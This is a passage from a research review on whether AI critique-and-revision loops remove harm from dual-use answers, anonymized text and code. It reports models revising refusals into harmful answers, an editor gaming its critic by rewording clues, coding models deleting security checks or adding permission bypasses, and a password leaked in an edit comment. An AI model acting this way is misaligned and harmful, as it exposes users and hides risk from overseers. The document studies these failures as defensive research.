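The real unsafe rates may also be higher than those in the table, because the grader rated harm lower than people did. Uppaal and colleagues had people rate 120 answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On dual-use prompts, the grader's harm scores averaged 0.71 points lower than the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.08 points lower on benign and malicious prompts. If the grader underrated harm equally across all response modes, reframed answers would still be the safest. But they are also the most likely to look responsible, and if that led the grader to underrate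 their harm more, the real gap is smaller.

When a model gave safe answers to both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, the dual-use answer was only slightly less helpful, by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is consistent with the limit on usefulness that Glukhov and colleagues proved, because the tasks that received two safe answers may mostly be those where the answers to the legitimate and harmful questions had little in common.

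### The same request in different words

Models were also inconsistent when only the wording of a request changed. Uppaal and colleagues compared the answers to all five wordings of each dual-use prompt. On average, models answered all five safely for 53.24% of prompts, answered all five unsafely for 21.39%, and gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers for the other 25.37%.

The underlying task and the choice of model still mattered more than the wording. About a third of the answers to dual-use prompts were unsafe. If each of the five answers in a set had independently carried that risk, only about 13% of sets would have been entirely safe and fewer than 1% entirely unsafe.

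Some of the mixed results may be due to chance rather than wording. The researchers ran the models they accessed through online services at default settings, which normally include some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Asking each question five times in identical words would have shown how many mixed sets to expect by chance.

Either explanation is a concern for a revision loop because each round is in effect a new prompt. If small changes or chance can move an answer from safe to unsafe, a later round can bring back a hazardous detail that an earlier one removed.

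### Missing a risk, or seeing it and answering anyway

To find out why models gave unsafe answers, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the dual-use prompts it had answered unsafely again, without its earlier answers, and asked whether each called for an unrestricted answer, a restricted answer or a refusal. If the model chose an unrestricted answer, they counted a *detection failure*, because it had not identified the need for limits. They counted either of the other choices as an *execution failure*, because the model could identify that need but had not limited its original answer accordingly.

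Both kinds of failure were common, and their proportions varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's failures were more often failures of execution, which Uppaal and colleagues link to its safe-completion training. Models with similar safety rates could fail for different reasons, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what needs fixing.

Two studies of models' internals also suggest that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the internal direction that represents harmfulness with the one that represents refusal. In the open model GPT-OSS, their similarity was only 0.16, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports an even weaker relation in a multilingual model, which detected harm in its middle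 layers and produced the refusal mainly in its late ones.

A critique loop has a better chance of fixing execution failures than detection failures. In an execution failure, the model already gives the right judgement when prompted for it, and a critique step includes that prompt. A detection failure is likely to survive if the same model is also the critic.

However, the split may not carry over exactly. A question that lists "restricted answer" as an option gives the model a cue that restrictions might be needed, so some apparent execution failures may be detection failures. Menke and Tan found a similar difference in their small models, which did well on a multiple-choice safety test but varied greatly in how well they criticised their own answers.

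A critic has an advantage over Uppaal and colleagues' models because it can read the draft. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, argue that a user can disguise the purpose of a request, but that an attempt to answer it often reveals the harm. They trained models to summarise their intended answer in hidden reasoning and check the summary against safety policies before replying, so the reply may be safe even when the summary is not. A model may therefore notice some risks in the draft that it missed in the prompt. They also found that instructions alone were not enough and the models needed training, although 500 examples worked about as well as the full set of 80,000.

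### What happens when models revise their answers

All the OpenSafeIntent results come from single answers, so they cannot show whether repeated critique and revision would fix the unsafe ones. Experiments with repeated revision suggest that the outcome depends heavily on the reviser's goal. In *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had the small model Qwen2.5-3B answer harmful prompts and refine its answers for up to 16 rounds, without any instruction about safety. Harmful answers became more common, and answers changed from safe to harmful almost twice as often as the reverse, because the model tended to begin by justifying a refusal and then "improve" the answer until it did what the user wanted.

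An earlier study found that self-refinement made models safer, and Yang and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because their prompts had no safety instructions. In their experiments, revision added hazardous information, since a refusal contains none and the model had to supply it. The risk is greatest in loops whose critic looks only for helpfulness or quality. When models from different families revised their answers together, the rate of harmful answers gradually fell. Yang and colleagues used a yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o mini, so the results do not show how hazardous the answers were.

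Models explicitly told to find a safer task can make their answers more helpful without making them noticeably more harmful. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), seven models restated sensitive requests as legitimate needs, then rewrote their own original answers to meet those needs. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, rated the rewritten answers more helpful on balance for every model except Mistral 7B. It rated the two versions equally harmless in at least 90% of cases.

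Rewriting the answer accounted for most of the method's benefit. When the researchers skipped that step with Qwen3.5 27B on one set of prompts, the new answer lost to the original 76% of the time. When they instead skipped restating the request, the results were about as good as with the full method.

SHARD provides little evidence about removal, though, because the original answers to the most harmful prompts were usually refusals and had no hazardous information to remove. A tie on harmlessness shows that the rewrite added no obvious harm. Both versions could in principle have been equally harmful, but a separate safety classifier judged 91.5% to 100% of the rewritten answers safe.

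*Statutory AI* (2026) starts from worse drafts. Four rounds of *Constitutional AI*-style critique and revision lowered the answers' vulnerability, as assessed by two model judges, by at least 42 percentage points. A single round in which the critic received all the relevant legal articles lowered it by at least 52 points and succeeded in some cases where the four rounds had failed. Giving the critic better information therefore seems to help more than adding rounds, at least when the standard is written down. These figures, like Menke and Tan's, come from judges who rated the text.

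No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared what readers know about a hazardous subject after reading a model's draft with what they know after reading the model's own revision. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) compares answers before and after correction, but relies on model judges and preference scores. *CyberDualEval* (November 2026) scores how much a cybersecurity task could contribute to an attack and leaves scoring models' responses to future work.

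Researchers could run most of this experiment without any dangerous material. They could invent technical secrets like Linden's, write drafts that contain them, and have a model revise each draft once by abstraction and once by reframing. Readers would then take an inference test on each version. Some readers should be experts, because a revision that removes only the steps will look much safer when it is tested on beginners.

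## Private details after rounds of anonymization

Researchers have measured removal most directly in anonymization, because testers know the hidden fact, such as a writer's age or home town, and can check a reader's guesses against it.

### Why deleting names is not enough

Organisations that release text about people often start with a program that blanks out names, addresses and dates. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by imitating an attacker who already knows a few things about a person and wants to learn more from the released records. They used real ChatGPT conversations and patient descriptions from medical exam questions.

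To set up the attack, a language model split each original record into single claims. The attacker received three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded, as if from gossip or social media. A search program then picked the sanitized record that matched the most claims, and a language model compared that record with the person's original to score how much information remained.

After Microsoft's commercial Azure tool removed identifiers from the medical records, the attack still recovered 74% of the information. The tool made little difference, since the attack recovered only 85% from the untouched records. That figure was below 100% because the search sometimes picked the wrong record. The three known claims alone revealed only 20%. Xin and colleagues treat such figures as lower bounds.

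Paraphrasing changed the wording much more than the content. When GPT-4o paraphrased the medical records after sanitizing them, their distance from the originals in wording rose from 0.28 to 0.66, where 1 means no shared wording. Their distance in meaning rose only from 0.15 to 0.33. Checking only for matching words would have greatly overestimated the protection.

*Differential privacy* offers something these methods lack, a mathematical guarantee. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result only by a limited amount. For any two collections D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of results S,

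P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget (smaller means stronger protection), and δ is a very small allowance for failure. With ε = 3, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most about 20, apart from that allowance.

Xin and colleagues trained a small model on the records and had it write new, synthetic ones. Without differential privacy, the attack recovered 48% of the medical information in these records. When they added noise during training to meet a privacy budget of 1,024, it recovered 10%. But the private synthetic records no longer helped a model answer the exam questions. It answered 69% correctly with the original patient descriptions, 44% with no description and 42% with the private synthetic ones.

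The guarantee cannot explain this protection, because e^1024 has 445 digits and so the inequality permits almost anything. A budget of 3 gave nearly the same results, with 8% recovered and 41% of questions answered correctly. The noise probably protected patients mainly by making the text too garbled to carry much information about anyone.

### Guess, edit and guess again

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*, proposed a loop called *adversarial anonymization*. Its critic reads a text and guesses eight private details about the writer: age, sex, location, occupation, education, relationship status, income and place of birth. It also explains which clues led to each guess.

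The reviser receives the text and these explanations, and edits the clues. It is told to generalise details and not to invent them, so "my husband and I" may become "my partner and I" but not "my wife and I". The edited text then goes back to the critic. The loop ends when the critic can no longer infer any of the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

As an invented example, suppose a teacher wants to post a story online without revealing her job.

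| Version | Text | Critic's guess | Clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "I missed the last bus after parents' evening, so I slept in the staff room. The children were thrilled to find me there when the bell rang." | Teacher | Parents' evening, children |
| After round 1 | "I missed the last bus after a late meeting, so I slept in the staff room. Everyone was thrilled to find me there when the bell rang." | Teacher | Staff room, bell |
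| After round 2 | "I missed the last bus after a late meeting, so I slept at work. Everyone was thrilled to find me there in the morning." | Nurse, office worker or shop manager | Nothing definite |

A program that removes names would leave the draft unchanged, because it contains no names. Two rounds of critique and revision hide the job and keep the story, although the story is somewhat less charming without the children.

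Both models receive only the current version of the text. Unlike the critic in Self-Refine, this critic can catch a reworded clue without the earlier drafts, because the clue still supports the same guess.

### How much the loop removed

Staab and colleagues tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users whose attributes people had already labelled. GPT-4 critiqued and revised the comments, and also inferred the attributes from the final text. It inferred 86.7% of them correctly from the unedited comments, 66.3% after Azure had masked the comments, 45.3% after three rounds of critique and revision, and 41.6% after five. The paper highlights the difference between 66.3% with Azure and 45.3% after three rounds. Compared with the unedited comments, three rounds cut accuracy by about 41 percentage points.

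Dipper, a model that only paraphrases, gave little extra privacy and made the text much less useful. When GPT-4 edited under the same instructions but without the critic's guesses, it achieved less privacy in five rounds than the full loop did in two, and it ended about 10 points behind. The two versions differed only in the feedback, so the critic's guesses clearly helped.

The edited comments also stayed readable. In a study with 50 participants, texts from the loop scored 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the original meaning, on a scale from 0 to 1. Azure's texts, which contained rows of asterisks, scored 0.38 and 0.47. But the loop's texts lost some meaning with each round, and their meaning scores were 0.79, 0.73 and 0.67 after one, two and three rounds.

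The loop removed precise details much better than general ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3% of cases where the label was a city, but the right country in 46.1% of cases where the label was a country. Some of those countries may have been easy to guess, since always answering "United States" would probably often be correct for Reddit users.

The overall 41.6% is also hard to interpret without a baseline for guessing. Sex accounted for 244 of the 863 labels, so a reader who tossed a coin for those and got everything else wrong would score about 14%. Staab and colleagues found that some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes. In one case, GPT-4 correctly guessed that a man had written a comment about a bad haircut, while saying that nothing in it indicated the writer's sex. The loop therefore probably removed more than the final figure suggests.

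A single wrong guess by the critic is weak evidence that the private information is gone. In one published example, a 45-year-old had written a comment about high school fashions. After the first edit, the critic guessed the writer's age as 38, 40 or 42. These guesses were wrong, but the clues were still in the text, and after a second edit the critic guessed 42, 45 or 48. Only the third edit removed the mentions of neon windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the guesses then fell to between 28 and 35.

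### Why this critic is harder to satisfy

The critic in adversarial anonymization scores what it can infer from a text, whereas a toxicity classifier scores the text's surface wording. If the reviser replaces "the children" with "the little ones", a critic that checks for a list of school-related words may not flag the new version, but one that guesses occupations will still guess "teacher". Rewording therefore improves the critic's score much less, and the score is a much closer measure of residual harm. In effect, every round includes an inference test, though a simpler one than the leakage formula of Glukhov and colleagues, which also counts changes in confidence.

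Some revisions still reword a private detail without removing it. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *GRASP*, traced the comment "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", written by someone with a low income. When large commercial models ran the loop, they changed "paycheck" to "income" or "expenses", and a reader could still tell that the writer was short of money. The critic can object only to inferences it makes itself, so its knowledge and instructions limit what the loop can remove.

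### Edits that fit one reader

The reviser may learn to hide details only from the model in the loop. Staab and colleagues tested this by giving the edited comments to other models. Results from Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B largely matched GPT-4's for the first four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4 overestimated the privacy of its own edits by about 4 points. The edits were therefore somewhat fitted to GPT-4, but the effect was small and appeared late. Weaker models inferred less than GPT-4 in every round, so using them to evaluate the edits would have made the edits look safer than they were.

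All of these readers looked for the same eight attributes, but Xin and colleagues changed the attack as well as the reader. They ran three rounds of the loop with GPT-4o on their two collections and then tried to link the results to individual people. The attack recovered 47% of the information in the medical records and 54% in the conversations. Both figures are lower than Azure's 74% but well above the 20% and 35% that the attacker's three claims revealed on their own. Most of a patient's record is about symptoms and test results, which the critic wasn't instructed to look for, so these figures reflect the list of attributes more than fitting.

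*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) provides better evidence that the list matters. The study used 53 interviews from a collection that Anthropic had published without names. An AI agent with web search had already linked each interview to a specific person or a small group, such as a paper's coauthors. Three such agents then tried to make the same links from edited versions of the interviews.

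| Editing method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Masking names and other identifiers | 26 to 40 |
| Loop by Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 |
| New method, same eight attributes | 3 to 14 |
| New method, attributes chosen for each interview | 0 to 7 |

The ranges cover the three agents and, for the new method, several underlying models. The new method uses the same guess-and-edit loop to find risky passages, then rewrites only those. This more careful rewriting kept more of the useful content but did little for privacy. With GPT-4.1 and the original eight attributes, the agents re-identified an average of 10.7 interviews, compared with 11 for the older loop. Privacy improved much more when a model with web search first read each interview and added to those attributes other details that might identify the speaker. Li and colleagues conclude that privacy depends mainly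 on what the critic looks for.

Attackers are also getting better. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes an automated attack that matched pseudonymous accounts. It found up to 68% of the true matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

### A small model that learned to disguise clues

With a commercial model in the loop, users have to send their private text to another company. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh therefore trained Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a user's own machine, to do all the work. They first fine-tuned it on examples from GPT-4o so that it could edit texts, guess attributes and judge usefulness. They then kept a frozen copy as the critic and trained the editor by reinforcement learning. For each text, the editor wrote eight versions, the frozen copy scored them, and training favoured those that scored above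 the group's average. The reward was

reward = 0.9 × privacy + 0.1 × usefulness

privacy = 0.7 × (share of attributes with no confident guess) + 0.3 × (1 − average confidence of the remaining guesses)

A version scored −1 if its usefulness fell below 0.55, or if its length was less than half or more than twice the original's. Without the length limits, the editor learned to keep details private by writing almost nothing.

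In the final test, a separate model, GLM-5, inferred 62.0% of the private attributes from the originals of 723 synthetic comments. It inferred 26.0% after the small model had anonymized them for two rounds and 19.5% after four. After five rounds of the older loop with Claude Haiku 4.5, it inferred 36.5%. But the small model also changed the comments more, scoring 0.61 for preserving meaning after two rounds and 0.42 after four, compared with 0.76 for Claude. On 500 harder texts that only implied the private details, GLM-5's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 33.2% after anonymization. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh combined privacy and usefulness into one score for these texts, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude scored slightly higher than their small model.

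The most relevant result for laundering comes from a version of the reward that penalised only correct guesses. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh report that the editor then kept the revealing clue and reworded it just enough to make the frozen copy guess wrong, so a stronger reader could still recover the detail. They solved the problem by penalising every confident guess, right or wrong, so the editor could no longer avoid the penalty by misleading the frozen copy.

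The description is a clear case of laundering without intent, but the measurements provide little support for it. On the harder texts, the paper compares 43.0% accuracy under the faulty reward with 37.7% under the corrected one, but these figures come from different rounds. After three rounds of each, the gap was only 39.5% to 37.7%, and after two rounds the faulty reward did slightly better. On the easier comments, the corrected reward was ahead by about 2 points in those rounds, which is no larger than the difference between two figures the paper gives for its own full model after two rounds (26.0% and 28.1%). The evidence that the rewording hid private details from one reader but not another is therefore mainly what Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh saw during training.

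### Secrets that are not personal attributes

In RedacBench, Jeon and colleagues gave models a written policy, such as a rule to keep investment details confidential, and asked them to remove whatever it covered. Such policies can cover company secrets that don't fit a list of eight attributes. The benchmark has 187 policies and 514 real texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. Two annotators checked and corrected a list of 8,053 facts stated or implied in these texts. Each fact counts as sensitive or harmless under a given policy.

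Jeon and colleagues adapted Staab and colleagues' method to written policies and compared this version with masking. They then used GPT-4.1 mini to judge which facts a reader could still infer. The table shows two of the eleven models.

| Model and method | Sensitive facts removed | Harmless facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, masking | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, one round | 63.4% | 57.2% |
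| GPT-5 mini, two rounds | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, masking | 44.6% | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one round | 59.5% | 68.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rounds | 68.5% | 55.8% |

GPT-5 mini removed the largest share of sensitive facts in this comparison, 80.9%, but it still left almost a fifth of them in place and destroyed most of the harmless facts. Extra rounds helped most models, but with GPT-4.1 nano, the share of sensitive facts removed fell from 64.1% to 61.7% in the second round.

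Claude's second round was also less selective than its first. The first round removed 59.5% of the sensitive facts and 31.4% of the harmless ones. The second removed 22% of the remaining sensitive facts and 19% of the remaining harmless ones, which is not much better than deleting facts at random. GPT-5 mini's second round was more selective, removing 48% and 34%. Later rounds may therefore reduce residual harm partly by removing content of every kind.

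GPT-4.1 mini made few errors as a judge, missing 1.45% of the facts in the original texts and wrongly reporting 2.62% of facts as present after the supporting evidence had been removed. Jeon and colleagues point out that the emails have been public for years, so a model may have learned them in training and may "infer" a deleted fact from memory.

### When the reader can get the answer elsewhere

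For hazardous knowledge, the reader would normally already know the answer. Anonymization has a milder version of this problem. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews based on the public details of real people and asked AI models to name each person. Without web search, three models correctly named 15% to 28% of the people. The interviews contained no names, so the models were combining hints in the text with what they had learned in training.

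Using such a reader as the critic would break the loop's stopping rule. If the hidden fact is in textbooks, the critic can state it correctly even when the text contains no trace of it. The reviser would then keep deleting harmless material because of guesses that didn't come from the text. The critic would therefore need to answer once before reading the text and once after, with web search both times, and should object only if the text improved its answer.

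Even then, a text can do harm by showing a reader what to look for. In Wen and Li's tests with web search, agents named the right person in 91% of cases once that person appeared in their search results. Finding the right page was the hard part, and even the most successful agent did so for only 53% of the interviews. A technical text with every step removed could likewise remain dangerous if it still contained the name of the one method worth searching for. A test of this would have to measure how much time or effort the text saves, since a reader with enough of both might reach the same answer without it.

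The critic would also need a list of the right details to check. Li and colleagues obtained their largest gain by adding attributes to their list, and a model could find those attributes for an interview by searching the web. But a hazardous procedure may depend on dozens of facts, some of which matter only in combination, and listing them would probably take an expert.

Another difference is that the clues to a private detail are often incidental. The story of the missed bus works without the school, but the hazardous fact in a technical text may be exactly what a legitimate reader needs. In that case, the limit that Glukhov and colleagues proved applies however good the critic is. False details were among the more effective edits in Wen and Li's tests, lowering average accuracy from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors. Replacing the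 hazardous fact with a false one doesn't solve the problem, however, because a false step in a laboratory protocol could injure someone, whereas a false hobby in an anonymous interview may do little damage.

Finally, the critic's explanations would be hazardous if the method were applied to dangerous knowledge. In adversarial anonymization, the critic writes down the private detail and the reasoning that led to it, and the reviser reads both. A similar record of dangerous knowledge could be more useful to an attacker than the draft. A safer critic might mark the passages to change without stating what it had inferred from them. But the reviser would then have less information, and GPT-4's edits were clearly worse without the critic's guesses.

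## Security flaws after rounds of code revision

Code is a useful test of whether revision removes harm, because researchers can attack the revised program to see whether it is still vulnerable. Security tests and expert reviewers can also check it independently of the revision loop. In one respect, code is an easier case than hazardous information. Nobody needs a security flaw, so a reviser can remove it without making the program less useful.

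Suppose Linden's, the invented bakery, has a web page where customers look up orders by number. The draft code shows an order and the buyer's address to anyone who enters the order number. The critic objects that strangers can read customers' orders, and the reviser changes the page.

| Outcome | What the revised page does |
|---|---|
| Old flaw kept in a new form | Asks visitors to log in, then shows any order to any customer |
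| Old flaw removed | Shows customers only their own orders |
| New flaw introduced | Shows customers only their own orders, but saves their passwords in a public file |

Only the page with the added login is a case of laundering, and only if the critic stops objecting to it. Counting flaws would not reveal this, because the draft, the page with the login and the page that exposes passwords each have one flaw.

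### Ten rounds from secure code

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten samples of C and Java code in which scanners and experts had found no flaws. (A scanner searches code for known flaw patterns without running it.) GPT-4o revised each sample for ten rounds under each of four types of prompt, with no human help between rounds. The researchers checked all 400 revised versions with several scanners and by hand, and rated the severity of each flaw.

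Samples averaged 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The type of prompt made a large difference.

| What the prompts asked for | Distinct flaws | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster code or lower memory use | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

The difference is probably partly due to how much code each prompt added, since flaws became more common as the programs grew more complex. Under the security prompts, 27% of rounds improved security on balance, and most of these were among the first three. GPT-4o added input checks and fixed obvious memory errors, but later rounds often introduced subtler flaws. About a fifth of the flaws under these prompts were cryptographic errors, and GPT-4o often replaced standard library functions with its own versions.

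This experiment started with code that had no known flaws, so revision could only leave it as good or make it worse. The experiment therefore cannot show whether revision removes a flaw in the original draft or only disguises it. The paper also reports a 37.6% rise in critical flaws after five rounds, which is hard to interpret because the starting samples had none.

The flaws that GPT-4o introduced seem to have lasted. Shukla and colleagues found 387 distinct flaws, but the averages imply roughly 1,850 if a flaw is counted again in each version that contains it. A typical flaw would therefore have survived for about five rounds. The counts do not show whether flaws changed form between rounds.

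### Protective checks that disappear

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 Python and Java programs that already had defences and tests. GPT-4o revised each program for ten rounds under each of four types of prompt, producing 96 chains of revisions. The scanner Semgrep found more flaws at the end than at the start in 43.7% of the chains. The rate was 52.8% for prompts that asked for new features and 28.6% for prompts that explicitly asked for stronger security. These last two figures may be approximate, since neither gives a whole number of chains out of 24.

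Scanners also miss some of the damage. In one published case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked users' input before it reached the database. The database commands had another protection, and neither Semgrep nor a second scanner, CodeQL, reported a new flaw. In another case, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and added a way to bypass the permission check.

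A program can lose such a check and still work, because the check has no visible effect until someone misuses the program. If a reviser deletes the ownership check from Linden's order page, customers can still look up their own orders, so an ordinary test passes. Scanners are also poorly suited to finding missing checks. According to *SPLASH* (2026), they excel at flagging dangerous code, but a missing check often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

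### When a scanner has to approve each round

Chen and colleagues then compared several safeguards using the small model GPT-5-Nano. In one, Semgrep scanned the code after every round, and the loop rejected any revision in which it found new flaws. To look for hidden damage, such as deleted checks, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before the first round and after the last. These reviews did not influence the revisions.

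| Safeguard | Chains with more serious flaws, by scanner | Chains with more hidden flaws, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Scanner approval | 0% | 20.8% |
| Passing tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner approval and passing tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| New framework | 0% | 2.1% |

The zeros were guaranteed, because those loops rejected every revision that would have raised the scanner's count. But hidden damage was more common when the scanner had to approve revisions than when there was no safeguard. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have treated a clean scan as proof of safety and attempted larger changes.

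Their data offer little support for this explanation. The model changed about as many lines of code with scanner approval as without it (71,348 and 71,998), and hidden damage was even more common in the loop that used only tests. The increase may also be due to chance. If each safeguard had 96 chains, as in their other experiments, the comparison is between 20 chains and 12. A safer conclusion is that scanner approval made the scanner's results perfect without reducing hidden damage.

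Scanners are unreliable even when there is a pattern to find. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared scanner results with human-validated labels for 1,080 samples of AI-written code. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, close to the true share of 61%. But only 65% of its reports on individual samples were correct, so it wrongly flagged about as many secure samples as it missed insecure ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve AI-written code, warns that relying on scanners alone overestimates security by 7 to 21 times.

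### Making protective checks hard to remove

The new framework replaces security advice with conditions that the loop enforces. Before each round, the framework looks for parts of the code that protect the program, which Chen and colleagues call *semantic anchors*. Some are functions with revealing names, such as names starting with "validate". It finds others by tracing the path from user input to sensitive operations, such as opening a file, and looking for functions along the way that can stop bad input. The reviser may move an important anchor only if the replacement protects the program equally well.

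Every revision then has to meet four conditions:

- The program passes its tests.
- The scanner finds no increase in serious flaws.
- The numbers of added and deleted lines stay within set limits.
- The important anchors are still in place.

If a revision fails, the reviser gets an explanation and tries again. The framework also turns repeated failures into general advice for later rounds. When the reviser runs out of attempts, the loop keeps the previous version. On Linden's order page, the ownership check would be an anchor, so the loop would reject a revision that deleted the check even if it passed the tests and the scan.

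With the full framework, hidden damage occurred in only 2.1% of chains, but the loop completed 77% of the requested improvements, compared with 100% without safeguards. Making fewer changes cannot fully explain the lower rate of hidden damage, because the loop with scanner approval and tests changed even less code and still had hidden damage in 12.5% of chains.

It is less clear how much the anchors contributed. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the framework to test their effects, they reported scanner results but not hidden damage. The 2.1% also depends on a single model's reviews, although the researchers confirmed three example cases by hand.

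Anchors can only protect defences that already exist, so they would not fix an order page that never had an ownership check. For hazardous information, the closest equivalent would be a list of forbidden facts to check for after every round.

### Telling old flaws from new ones

Neither of these experiments can identify laundering, because both compare total numbers of flaws. Two studies from August 2026 track individual scanner findings instead. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, write programs for 26 tasks, review them and repair them once. Scanner findings fell by 42% on average, or by 57% when the reviser also received the scanners' reports. But 15% to 22% of repairs introduced at least one type of finding that was not in the draft. Surikov did not test whether the repaired programs still worked.

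Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, tracked 30 security checks through up to five rounds of repairs to code that configures cloud services. In 13.8% of 5,968 runs, the code failed a check that it had passed in the previous round. The rate was 3.3% when the researchers excluded cases where only part of a configuration failed. More than a third of the regressions in the broader count disappeared in later rounds. Most regressions followed a restructuring of the code, which fits Chen and colleagues' examples of defences that vanished during unrelated improvements. The study used fairly old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large.

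Both studies can separate old findings from new ones, but they rely on scanners to do so. If a reviser rewrites a flaw so that the scanner no longer recognises it, the flaw counts as removed. If the scanner gives the rewritten flaw a different label, it can count as both a removal and a new flaw.

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, come closest to measuring laundering because they also checked security independently of the scanner that guided the model. The scanner, Semgrep, checks the program after each new line. When it raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, and the model continues with the alert in its instructions. Lunghi and colleagues compared each finished program with one the same model wrote without a scanner. They judged security with tests, live attacks or, for one set of tasks,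 a language model whose verdicts they had compared with those of two human experts.

| What happened after an alert | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert gone, program works and is secure | 18.1% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Alert gone, program works but is still insecure | 7.9% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Program no longer works | 9.0% | 15.9% | 22.6% |
| Alert remains, or program was already secure | 62.1% | 63.8% | 56.6% |
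| Program did not work without the scanner either | 2.8% | 9.4% | 11.3% |

Programs that were still insecure after the alert disappeared may be cases of laundering. Their share is an upper limit on how often laundering occurred, because a program also counts as insecure if the flagged flaw is gone but an unrelated one remains. The categories miss new flaws in programs that were secure without the scanner, since these all count as already secure.

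A cleared alert was better evidence that the flaw had been removed when the code came from DeepSeek, the most capable of the three models. DeepSeek revised 92 insecure programs so that they still worked and no longer triggered the alert, and 64 of these were secure. The figures were 15 of 35 for the larger Qwen model and 1 of 10 for the smaller one.

The scanner's results still made the methods look much better than they were. On the tasks best suited to scanners, Lunghi and colleagues tested four scanner-guided methods with each of the three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of programs that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two. False alarms, as well as laundering, contributed to this gap. Of the working programs that scanners had flagged, 39% to 52% were already secure, so clearing their alerts did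 not make them safer.

False alarms also did damage. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed a network setting that the task required, despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first.

### Coding agents in 2026

The ten-round results came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with newer models, and 10.5% of chains got worse with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3. The newer figures count only serious flaws, so they are not comparable with GPT-4o's 43.7%.

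Newer coding agents are good at fixing a flaw when they can see a test that exposes it. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on the model Qwen3.6 and showed them the security tests that their code had failed. The agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws without breaking the program. This is better evidence of removal than a clean scan, because the tests run the program and try to exploit it. But the agents had seen the tests, and in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents can pass nearly all visible tests and still fail hidden ones.

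Agents that had fixed a flaw were almost as likely to introduce the same type of flaw in a new session as agents that had never fixed one (26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5%). These are new flaws in new programs, so they are not laundering, but a developer who counts flaws across a whole project could easily confuse them with laundered ones.

The newest models also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fill in missing sections of real C and C++ projects. Each model did the same task twice, once with secure versions of similar code elsewhere in the project and once with less secure versions. The share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower on average with the less secure code. Warnings about existing code reduced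 the copying but did not stop it.

When Sun and colleagues asked the models to review their own insecure code, the models identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. A critique step could therefore catch many of these flaws, but it would miss about three in ten if the same model wrote and reviewed the code. Sun and colleagues confirmed the flaws with working attacks but did not have the models revise the code. No study appears to have had the agents of 2026 revise insecure code for many rounds and then attacked each version to see which original flaws survived in a new form.

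## Leaks that the revision itself creates

A reviser can remove a secret from a text and then reveal it by describing the edit. In one public conversation, a user asked an assistant to remove a password from some code before sending it on. The assistant replaced the password but quoted it in a comment saying it had been removed. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, call such a comment a *revision trace*, a statement in the delivered text that the writer removed or changed something.

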